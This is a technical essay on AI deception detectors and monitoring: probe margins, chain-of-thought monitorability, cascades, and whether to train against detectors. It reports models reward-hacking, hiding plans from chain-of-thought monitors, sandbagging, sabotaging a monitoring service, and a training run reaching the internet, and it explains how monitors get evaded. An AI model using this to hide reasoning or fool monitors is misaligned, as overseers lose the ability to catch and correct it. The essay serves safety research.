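All three methods prepare for attacks within a limit. For a linear probe, what that limit covers can be calculated exactly. If the weight vector w has length one, the shortest perturbation that moves an answer across the threshold is parallel to w, and its length equals the gap between the answer's score and the threshold. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, derives this distance for harmless inputs that an attacker wants flagged. By the same geometry, a deceptive answer with score s stays flagged under every perturbation shorter than s − t, where t is the threshold.

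Training has no such limit. In the hypothetical example from the beginning, deceptive answers scored 7 on average and the threshold was 5.33, so the margin was 1.67. Suppose each update lowers the scores of deceptive answers by 0.01. The average deceptive answer slips below the threshold after 167 updates. If adversarial training doubled the margin, this would take 334 updates, still fewer than the 400 in the coding runs by Wong and colleagues. In general, when every update moves the score by η in the same direction, the number of updates needed is

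T = (s − t)/η,

so doubling the margin only doubles the time.

The direction of the updates matters more than their size. If they raised and lowered the score at random, the typical change after T updates would be 0.01·√T, and covering a distance of 1.67 would take about 28,000 updates. Ordinary training unrelated to the detector may resemble this case. A penalty based on the detector's score gives the updates a consistent direction, and that is when a developer would want the guarantee to hold.

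A fixed margin also doesn't help against lies that scored below the threshold from the start, such as those in a shared blind spot, because the policy can shift to them without any perturbation.

For LAT and OAT, the guarantee is weaker still, because the robustness is in the policy's weights, which further training changes. The experiment on unwanted knowledge suggests that this robustness can disappear quickly. LAT had made the models resistant to attacks on their activations, yet 20 updates on two examples undid most of the forgetting. A typical reinforcement learning run would be less efficient because it would not aim directly at recovering the knowledge, but it has hundreds or thousands of updates.

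Even for perturbations within the limit, these methods provide evidence of robustness but don't prove it, because the inner search may not find the worst perturbation. There is a formula for the worst case with a single linear probe, but nobody can compute it for the many layers of a language model.

A developer could keep the detector robust by continuing adversarial training throughout reinforcement learning, with new perturbations for each version of the policy. This would account for changes in the policy's weights, but new kinds of deception would still need new labels.

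## More capable monitors and monitors with more information

Adversarial training prepares a detector or a policy for a limited amount of optimization. A different approach is to give the monitor an advantage over the policy. The monitor can be more capable, either because it is a larger model or because it has more time to reason. It can also have more information, such as the policy's chain of thought, its activations, the results of its tool calls, reference answers, or several samples of its reply to the same question.

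### Ability and information

According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect a policy's misbehaviour, depends on whether the relevant information is present and whether the monitor understands it.

The information sets a ceiling that no amount of ability can raise. Let p(x) be the probability that a deceptive answer gives the monitor the input x, and q(x) the same probability for an honest answer. If the monitor flags a set S of inputs, then

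TPR − FPR = Σ_{x∈S} [p(x) − q(x)].

This sum is largest when S contains exactly the inputs that are more likely to come from deception. Since p and q each add up to one, it follows that

TPR − FPR ≤ ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the second sum runs over all inputs. A more capable monitor gets closer to the ceiling, while more information can raise it. Suppose a policy's deliberate mistakes look exactly like its honest ones. The ceiling is then zero, and even a perfect reasoner could only guess. If the policy writes down its plan in 80% of the deliberate cases and never in the honest ones, reading the chain of thought raises the ceiling to 0.8.

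A more capable monitor is therefore better at catching lies whose evidence is in the text but hard to recognise, such as a subtle bug, a flawed proof or a contradiction between two distant passages. Greater capability doesn't help it catch the Liars' Bench model that denies knowing a user's gender, because nothing in the model's answer contradicts the denial. Catching lies like this takes more information, and which kind helps depends on the lie.

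| Additional information | Lies it can reveal | Lies it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Those the policy plans in writing | Those that need no written reasoning |
| Activations | Those that contradict knowledge the policy represents but doesn't express | Those with no representation that a probe can read |
| Tool results | False reports of events, such as a failed test described as passed | False explanations of real events |
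| Reference answers | Wrong answers | Whether an error was deliberate, or a right answer came from cheating |
| Several samples | Stories that change between samples | Lies the policy tells consistently |

A monitor can sometimes fill in missing information from its own knowledge. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the product can still follow it.

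### How much ability helps

Wong and colleagues compared monitors of different capability that all had the same information. The policy wrote no chain of thought, so every LLM monitor could read only the policy's output. More capable monitors lost less accuracy between the start of training and the last 20 steps, which agrees with Aether's finding that its strong monitor was hard to evade. Extra reasoning time had no consistent effect, since it made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

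A larger model also isn't always a better monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared Google's models at recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower overall error than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On short prompts, Flash missed 8.6% of the attacks and flagged 14.1% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, while Pro missed 16.0% and flagged 6.7%. If the underlying scores were normal with equal spread, d′ would be about 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro. The two models were therefore about equally good at telling attacks from harmless requests on these prompts, but Pro required stronger evidence before it flagged one. Both models returned only a verdict, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust.

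### Reading the chain of thought

In an OpenAI experiment from March 2025, Baker and colleagues used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one on coding tasks. The monitor's advantage was access to the stronger model's chain of thought, and at first it detected reward hacking well. The researchers then penalised the stronger model for thoughts that the monitor flagged. The model kept hacking but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

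This is the selection effect from the toy calculation at the beginning, applied to reasoning. Training favours hacks the policy doesn't describe, which removes the information that gave the weaker monitor its advantage. A more capable monitor could still use any evidence left in the code, but it couldn't recover a plan the policy no longer writes down.

### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of tests for tracking this kind of loss. In some, the experimenter changes the policy's situation, for example by adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the policy took to solve a problem, or judge whether the policy's output has a property that the experimenter can check independently, such as containing a reward hack.

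The main measure is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the TPR and the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR).

A monitor that flags every answer or no answers scores zero. One that flags a random share r of answers scores r(1 − r), which is at most 0.25.

Longer chains of thought generally made policies easier to monitor in these tests. Longer reasoning gives more room for evidence of what the policy is doing. Monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs.

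The tests with hints are sensitive to noise. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Even if the hint has no effect, the hinted behaviour will by chance appear more often with the hint than without it in about half the problems. The original method counted a miss whenever the monitor found no influence on those problems. This produced an apparent fall in the detection of sandbagging late in one large reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to select problems on which the hint has a clear effect and the other 40% to measure detection. From about step 600 of that run, fewer than 10% of problems passed the selection. That is too few for a reliable result, so the apparent fall is not evidence that the policy had learned to hide its reasoning.

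*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a simpler measure that doesn't require any misbehaviour. A language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly at the time. The researchers describe their method as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

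### GPT-6 Astra

Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. The monitor was the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort. It detected less from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's for most lengths, and less from the full record of reasoning and actions, but more from Astra's actions alone.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared chains of equal length. In other tests the gap remained, because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the experimenter's hint had influenced.

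Astra can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute measured the length of competition mathematics problem that each model solves half the time without a chain of thought. This time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Deception that needs less reasoning than this may leave no trace in the text, but longer tasks still do. When the researchers asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while it worked on software, a monitor with the full record always noticed.

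OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but Astra still became better at controlling what it wrote there during reinforcement learning. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Monitorability can therefore fall even if developers keep the monitor's scores out of the reward.

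The loss also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Either better behaviour or a monitor that caught half as much could explain this. OpenAI also bases its conclusion that Astra behaves better on separate alignment tests, and most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade.

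### Cascades

Running a strong monitor on every answer is expensive. A cascade uses a cheap detector first and sends only the doubtful cases to the strong one. In Google's version, a probe gives each input a score s, and two thresholds decide what happens next:

- if s is at or below τ₁, the input passes without further review
- if s is between τ₁ and τ₂, an LLM monitor decides
- if s is at or above τ₂, the probe flags it without further review.

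The average compute per input is c_probe + f·c_LLM, where f is the share of inputs between the thresholds. The LLM uses more than 10,000 times as much compute as the probe, so f determines almost all of the average.

When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade of probe and Flash had a lower error than either alone. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the savings are more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

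Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found something similar at Anthropic with prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Their cascade cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance. They suggest that a cascade can outperform its stronger stage because the two stages make different errors. With a low threshold, the weaker first stage clears many harmless prompts that the stronger stage would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

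In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. Deception detectors that average over all tokens could have the same problem with long agent transcripts, where a lie may occupy only one sentence.

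Google tested these probes on detecting misuse in users' requests. It did not test them on deception in the model's outputs, or under training that rewards the model for low scores. Even for misuse, Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the detector.

Under training pressure, the first stage would be the weak point. The strong monitor never receives an answer that scores below τ₁, so

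TPR of the cascade ≤ share of deceptive answers that score above τ₁.

Suppose 98% of lies initially score above τ₁ and the LLM monitor catches 90% of those it reads. If the probe flags none of them outright, the cascade catches about 88% of lies. If training then lowers the share above τ₁ to 10%, the cascade catches at most 10%, however capable the LLM is. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker need only get the weak stage to classify a prompt as harmless.

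A developer could watch for this by also sending the strong monitor a random sample of the answers that the probe passes. If 1% of these were lies and the monitor caught 90% of them, it would catch at least one in a sample of 500 about 99% of the time. This check takes little compute, but it can find only lies that the strong monitor can recognise. The developer would also have to keep the check's results out of the reward to avoid training against it.

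### When no stronger trusted model exists

The newest and most capable model has no stronger model to monitor it. A developer can monitor it with an older, less capable model, as OpenAI did when Sol monitored Astra. Another copy of the new model would match its ability, but the developer has as much reason to distrust the copy as the original. There are three main proposals for offsetting a weaker monitor's disadvantage.

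#### More information

Giving monitors more information worked well in OpenAI's sabotage tests. The researchers instructed Astra to complete a coding task and a hidden harmful one, such as disabling a monitoring service. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought. It almost never succeeded undetected when a monitor designed for the test also read its actions, which record the changes that sabotage requires.

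Sandbagging leaves much less evidence. In one test, instructing a model to sandbag lowered its accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. If every deliberate error replaced a correct answer, about half of the wrong answers were deliberate. A monitor with the reference answers could identify every wrong answer but not which ones were deliberate. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring had the full record and caught almost none of this sandbagging, by either Astra or Sol. A monitor that read only the chain of thought and looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's, even when Sol was instructed to hide it, but less than 11% of Astra's under the same instructions. Detection therefore depended on what the monitor was looking for as well as what it could read.

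Monitors may also get less readable information. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers feared this would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning people can't read at all. They did not claim that the architecture had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, and OpenAI doubts that it explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring as an alternative.

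#### More computation per check

The simplest way to use more computation is to have the same monitor read an answer several times and average its scores. This reduces random variation but not consistent errors. If the errors of repeated readings have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for correlated detectors shows that any number of readings is equivalent to at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 independent ones, so d′ rises by at most 12%.

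Computation can be more useful if it produces new evidence. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test based on the idea that cheating usually takes less work than solving a problem.

1. The experimenter cuts off the policy's chain of thought at several points.
2. At each point, the policy has to answer immediately. On mathematics problems, it does so five times.
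3. The experimenter plots the average reward against the share of the chain of thought that the policy had written, and calculates the area under the curve.
4. An area larger than the original policy's average counts as evidence of cheating.

If the reasoning is cut at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length, an honest solution might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives an area under the curve of about 0.33. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.9 at the first cut and 1 at all the others, for an area of about 0.99.

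In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter policy could find the answer to each mathematics problem disguised as the problem's identification number. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the policy's full chain of thought had an F1 score of about 0.7, while TRACE came close to 1. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flags that are correct.) On a coding task, a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1 and TRACE scored 0.6. The monitors were many times larger than the policy, so their ability was probably not the main limit. The reasoning often looked like an ordinary solution, and TRACE used evidence that the full text did not contain.

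TRACE needs a chain of thought to truncate, and it assumes that the original policy didn't cheat. It would also miss deception that takes as much effort as honesty, such as a carefully constructed false report. The policies in these experiments were trained only on the task reward, so the results don't show whether TRACE would still work if its score became part of the reward.

#### Probes that improve with the model

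A probe reuses the policy's own computation, so a more capable policy might automatically provide a more capable detector. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe matched a separate classifier about 2% of the policy's size. Retraining only the policy's last layer produced a detector about as good as a classifier a quarter of the policy's size. If those ratios held for larger models, the detector's ability would grow with the policy's. But the researchers measured the ratios on a single large model, using harmful prompts rather than lies.

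The evidence for deception is less favourable. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters all reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on lies like those in their training data, which left larger models almost no room to do better. Results varied much more for unfamiliar kinds of deception. The table shows how well probes trained on role-play scenarios recognised answers in which the model contradicted its own beliefs.

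| Model size | AUROC on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.797 |
| 4 billion | 0.854 |
| 12 billion | 0.433 |
| 27 billion | 0.222 |

On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked the honest answer above the deceptive one in 78% of pairs. Choosing a different layer did not generally fix poor transfer between kinds of deception in the two larger models, which suggests that they represent these kinds more distinctly. More varied training data might help, as it did with unfamiliar writing styles, but the developer would need labelled examples of more kinds of deception.

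In SOLiD, undetected deception fell as models grew, but the larger models also lied less before training, so the fall doesn't show that a probe becomes harder to evade as the policy becomes more capable. A larger model may give the probe more information but also have more ways to deceive that the probe's training data don't cover.

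## Keeping the detector's scores out of training

Even a capable and well-informed detector can lose its advantage if training rewards the policy for evading it. The strictest way to prevent this is to keep the detector's scores out of training. The policy trains only on data that the detector never scores, and the developer runs the detector on separate data to decide whether the finished model is fit to use. Training then doesn't reward the policy for evading the detector, but it doesn't use the detector to penalize deception either, so the developer has to be willing to discard a model that fails.

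### What strict separation involves

1. Before training, the developer divides the prompts into a training set and a test set that don't overlap.
2. The policy trains on the training set, and the detector never scores its answers there.
3. The finished policy answers the test prompts, and the detector scores those answers.
4. The developer accepts or rejects the model by a rule written down beforehand, and uses the scores for nothing else.

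Step 2 rules out penalties, and also screening and SOLiD, since both use the detector's scores to shape what the policy learns.

Separation doesn't prevent representation drift, so the developer still has to check the detector on known cases of deception from the trained policy.

### Partial separation

A developer who wants to train against a detector and also test with it could apply the penalty on some prompts and test on others. The model then can't pass the test by memorising which answers to the training prompts weren't penalised. But a general habit learned on the training prompts can carry over to the test prompts, because the same model answers both. In Yue and Vance's experiment, twelve wrong verdicts about former capitals were enough to make a model refuse most questions of that kind, including new ones. A style of deception that the detector misses could spread from the training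 prompts to the test prompts in the same way.

Dividing training into stages protects the test better, because the developer can save a copy of the model before training starts to use the detector. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps and the penalty applies only in the last 100. A test on the copy from step 900 is as trustworthy as it would be under strict separation, although it doesn't cover what the last 100 steps changed. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives a reason to apply the penalty early instead. A weak model early in training may be unable to get around a test that it could easily fool later, and early pressure may shape its values before they settle. But every later version of the model will then have trained against the detector.

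Another option is to leave one kind of evidence ungraded, usually the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a chain of thought may contain information that training explicitly discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models, because of results like those of its March 2025 experiment.

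The policy has been hard to follow. A new automated system at OpenAI found that graders had read chains of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models, all already released. Anthropic has repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but a developer who relies on separation still needs software that checks what the graders can read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a requirement for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and this documentation could include the results of such checks.

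### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model. The developer keeps the detector out of training, and the resulting test catches 90% of deceptive models and passes 95% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(deceptive | pass) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2%.

About 13.5% of runs fail, and after each failure the developer trains another model. If the runs are independent, these retries don't change the 1.2% chance that a model that passes is deceptive. The chance that run n is the first to pass and produces a deceptive model is 0.135ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.01. The chance that it is the first to pass, whether or not its model is deceptive, is 0.135ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.865. Dividing the first chance by the second gives about 1.2% for every n.

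Now suppose the developer penalises the policy for failing the test, and the test's miss rate rises from 10% to 90%. If training still produces deceptive models 10% of the time, a model that passes has a 9.5% chance of being deceptive, so the test is almost worthless. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker on the street. You will find one by asking passers-by to translate a phrase, but if you first put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, you may find someone who looked it up.

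However, the penalty may also make deception rarer. If only 2% of runs are now deceptive, the figure is 1.9%. The general relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds(deceptive | pass) = odds(deceptive) × (miss rate / share of honest models that pass).

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses this relation to argue that neither approach is always better. If honest models pass as often as before, training against the detector is better only when it cuts the odds of deception by a larger factor than it raises the miss rate. Here the miss rate rises ninefold, so the odds of deception would have to fall more than ninefold, putting the deception rate below 1.2%.

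| Use of the detector | Runs that are deceptive | Miss rate | Passing models that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| In training, deception as common as before | 10% | 90% | 9.5% |
| In training, deception rarer | 2% | 90% | 1.9% |

The developer could not use the detector to tell the last two cases apart, because runs pass 94.5% of the time in one and 94.9% in the other, even though the risk differs by a factor of five.

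A penalty can even make passing the test a sign of deception. An honest model with small faults may admit to them, while a deceptive one never does, so a penalty for confessing mistakes could fall mainly on honest models. If 95% of deceptive models and 80% of honest ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to 11.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can afford to discard models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* considers a scenario in which each run costs $10 billion and the company will abandon only a few. The table shows the probability of ending up with a deceptive model if the developer uses the first model that passes, or the last model if they all fail. It uses the favourable case, in which training against the detector reduces deceptive runs to 2%.

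| Runs the developer can afford | Test only | Training against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.9% |

A developer who has only one attempt and will use the model whatever the test result gains nothing from testing, so training on the detector's scores is worthwhile if it reduces deception at all. A developer with three attempts does better by keeping the detector out of training, even compared with this favourable case of training on its scores.

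### Leaks through the developer's choices

Retries are rarely independent, because two runs may differ in only a few settings and the same people usually designed both. In the extreme case, the training recipe alone determines whether a model is deceptive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the recipe always produces honest models and a 10% chance that it always produces deceptive ones. If the first run passes, the model has a 1.2% chance of being deceptive, as before. If the first run fails, the chance that the recipe produces deceptive models rises to 67%, and a model that passes on the second run has a 17% chance of being deceptive. After two failures, a model that passes on the third run has a 79% chance of being deceptive.

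A developer who kept retrying this recipe until a run passed would end up with a deceptive model 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Each failure is evidence against the recipe, so the developer should count failures and at some point give up on the recipe.

Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, has a similar effect. Suppose the developer tests several checkpoints from one run and releases any that passes. If the test's errors were independent across checkpoints, a deceptive run would get at least one pass 41% of the time with five checkpoints and 88% of the time with twenty. The chance that the released model is deceptive would then be 4.4% with five checkpoints and 8.9% with twenty, compared with 1.2% for a single checkpoint. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller. Deciding in advance which checkpoint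 to test avoids the problem.

Using the detector's scores to change the training recipe is harder to rule out, because a ban would keep developers from learning from failed tests. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends running good tests on throwaway models to learn which training ideas to drop, rather than only rejecting models that fail. But a developer who keeps whichever changes lower the score may also keep changes that only make deception harder to detect. This danger is smaller when the developer can explain the improvement without the detector. For example, closing a loophole in a coding test removes a way to cheat, however the score changes. A developer who adjusts the mixture of training data until the score falls has no such explanation.

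Strict separation also conflicts with using detectors as alarms. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns, other models review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Such an alarm need not contribute to the reward, but if staff stop or change the runs that set it off, they select for runs that don't, either because the model behaved well or because the alarm missed something. This selection pressure is weak because people rarely intervene. Switching off the alarm to protect a test would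 be reckless, but the developer can use a different detector for the final test.

Outside assessors may be able to see how much information from the detector's scores has leaked into training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, with access that includes records of interventions in training. Unlike a final test score, those records could show how often staff changed a run after a bad result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had pledged.

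### From graded answers to ungraded thoughts

Hiding the chain of thought from the graders doesn't shield it from training. Suppose the policy writes a chain of thought c with probability π(c), and then an answer y with probability π(y|c). Even if the reward R(y) depends only on the answer, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[R(y) (∇log π(c) + ∇log π(y|c))].

The term ∇log π(c) makes thoughts more common if they tend to lead to well-rewarded answers, which is how reasoning models learn to reason. But if the reward includes a detector's penalty on the answer, the same term causes feedback spillover, in which the penalty changes the thoughts even though the detector scores only the answer.

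Suppose a policy cheats on coding tasks, sometimes after planning the cheat openly in its chain of thought and sometimes after only vague thoughts. When it plans openly, it also tends to leave revealing comments in the code, and an output monitor flags 80% of these programs, compared with 40% after vague thoughts. If every cheat earns 3.5 points and a flag subtracts 3, cheating earns an average of 1.1 points after open planning and 2.3 after vague thoughts. Training therefore favours vague thoughts, and a separate monitor that reads the chain of thought loses its evidence.

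Spillover can also happen because the same weights produce the thoughts and the answers. A policy that learns to leave certain subjects out of its answers may start leaving them out of its thoughts as well.

A developer could reduce the selection among thoughts by applying the detector's penalty only to the answer:

update = E[R_task(y) (∇log π(c) + ∇log π(y|c)) − λD(y) ∇log π(y|c)].

The task reward still shapes the thoughts, but the detector's score no longer directly reinforces some thoughts over others. The drawback is that the penalty can't train the policy to think in ways that lead to honest answers. The penalty can also still affect the thoughts through the weights they share with the answers. Preventing this would require separate weights for thoughts and answers.

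The amount of spillover in practice is uncertain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, though, chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. GPT-6 Astra's monitorability later declined in the same way on a larger scale, with most of the decline accompanied by shorter chains of thought. A model that needs fewer written steps will write fewer even if no detector is used in its training, so the decline is only weak evidence of spillover.

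Some rewards for the chain of thought may be safer than others. In an abstract quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Kaufmann and colleagues sort such rewards by whether they are aligned with the reward for the final output, independent of it or in conflict with it. In their experiments, rewards that conflicted with the output reward made chains of thought harder to monitor. The essay suggests that a penalty for thoughts about reward hacking is in conflict, because the output reward still favours the hack, while a reward for legible writing is probably close to independent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly considers it fine to reward either the reasoning process or the outcome, but warns against mixing the two.

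### The dispute over training on detectors

In 2025 Mowshowitz gave the strict position its best-known name, "the most forbidden technique". He argues that a developer can train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools for inspecting that process. Developers use those tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the underlying argument in 2022, that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

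In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda objects that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers already train on outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals. Internals might also let developers specify things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda wants research into whether developers of frontier models should train on internals, without claiming that they should start doing so.

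Bronson Schoen replies that a developer who trains on outputs can still test the model by inspecting its chain of thought and its activations, whereas one who trains on activations has nothing left to inspect if the bad behaviour seems to disappear. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many techniques. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes may still work, as may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The evidence so far is mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues could fit a new probe that detected hardcoding perfectly after the old ones had failed, but in Aether's experiment, training against one probe also made the other detectors worse.

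Kokotajlo proposes a different limit from Mowshowitz. He would set aside some measure of alignment and never train on it or anything remotely similar. This rule permits training on some detectors, and Nanda's position is compatible with it. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar, since detectors built in different ways can still fail together.

Probes may be easier to replace than chain-of-thought monitors, because a developer can fit new ones to other layers and other data, whereas all chain-of-thought monitors depend on the same text. Nanda therefore worries about refitting a probe every hundred steps or so while training against it. He expects this to teach a model to have internals that no probe can read, whereas after training against a frozen probe, the developer should still be able to fit a new one that works. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*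 provides some evidence against this worry, because new linear probes still worked on instructed lies after training against continuously updated probes, although the experiment did not reward the model for lying.

Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training on a detector's scores, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts and regards the use of interpretability in AI companies' safety reports as experimental. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI relies partly on activation probes to monitor its training runs.

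The two sides also disagree about how companies will behave. Schoen expects them to assume that a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda thinks that outside researchers could easily demonstrate any evasion, and that frontier training systems are so hard to modify that companies will adopt such methods only for large gains. Others in the discussion doubt that the systems are so hard to modify, and one estimates that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. If they are right, companies may start using a technique soon after it shows promise.

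#### The case for using several measures

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some, perhaps many, measures of good behaviour and keeping others for evaluation. It argues that if the measures are diverse enough, behaving well may be easier to learn than satisfying all of them dishonestly. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting backdoors into code without alerting monitors. When training used both an output monitor and a reasoning monitor, the model could not use its reasoning to increase its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. The test was demanding because the reward explicitly favoured sabotage, but it covered only one model.

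One objection to training on every available measure is that it leaves the developer with nothing to test with. The essay accepts that holding some measures out may be very important, but suggests that training on all of them might be safe if they are diverse enough. The experiments with ensembles give reason for caution, because detectors that seemed diverse shared many of their errors.

The essay also suggests a gentler response than a penalty. When a judge finds misbehaviour, it describes the problem in general terms, and the developer trains the model to follow a principle that rules out all misbehaviour of that kind. This might also discourage versions the judge would have missed. But the judge still determines which problems get corrected, so its scores influence training indirectly.

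How common and how harmful the misbehaviour is also matters. If a model often puts in too little effort, the developer learns little from seeing the same failure again, and correcting it makes the model more useful. But if attempts to escape oversight are rare, the developer may see only one, and losing the ability to detect the next would be much more harmful.

#### Adding a correction instead of replacing the behaviour

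The proposal "Add, don't replace" aims to use a monitor's verdicts without changing the behaviour that the monitor checks. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of a policy's actions. The developer follows each flagged action with a request to try again without misbehaving, then trains the policy against the monitor on the second attempt only. In deployment, the monitor should still flag 5% of first attempts, and the policy corrects the flagged ones.

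Training on corrections may also change the model's first attempts, because both come from the same weights. Goodfire's work on hallucinations suggests that this happens. Goodfire rewarded the model for how it dealt with flagged claims, and the model's unaided answers improved too. According to the proposal, the developer would notice such a change because the flag rate would fall below 5%, but evasion could also cause that fall.

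A cleaner solution is to put the correction training into an adapter that is active only during second attempts. The weights that produce the first attempt stay unchanged, so the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour as before. The training optimizes second attempts against the monitor, so the developer needs a different detector to check them. First attempts that the monitor misses go uncorrected.
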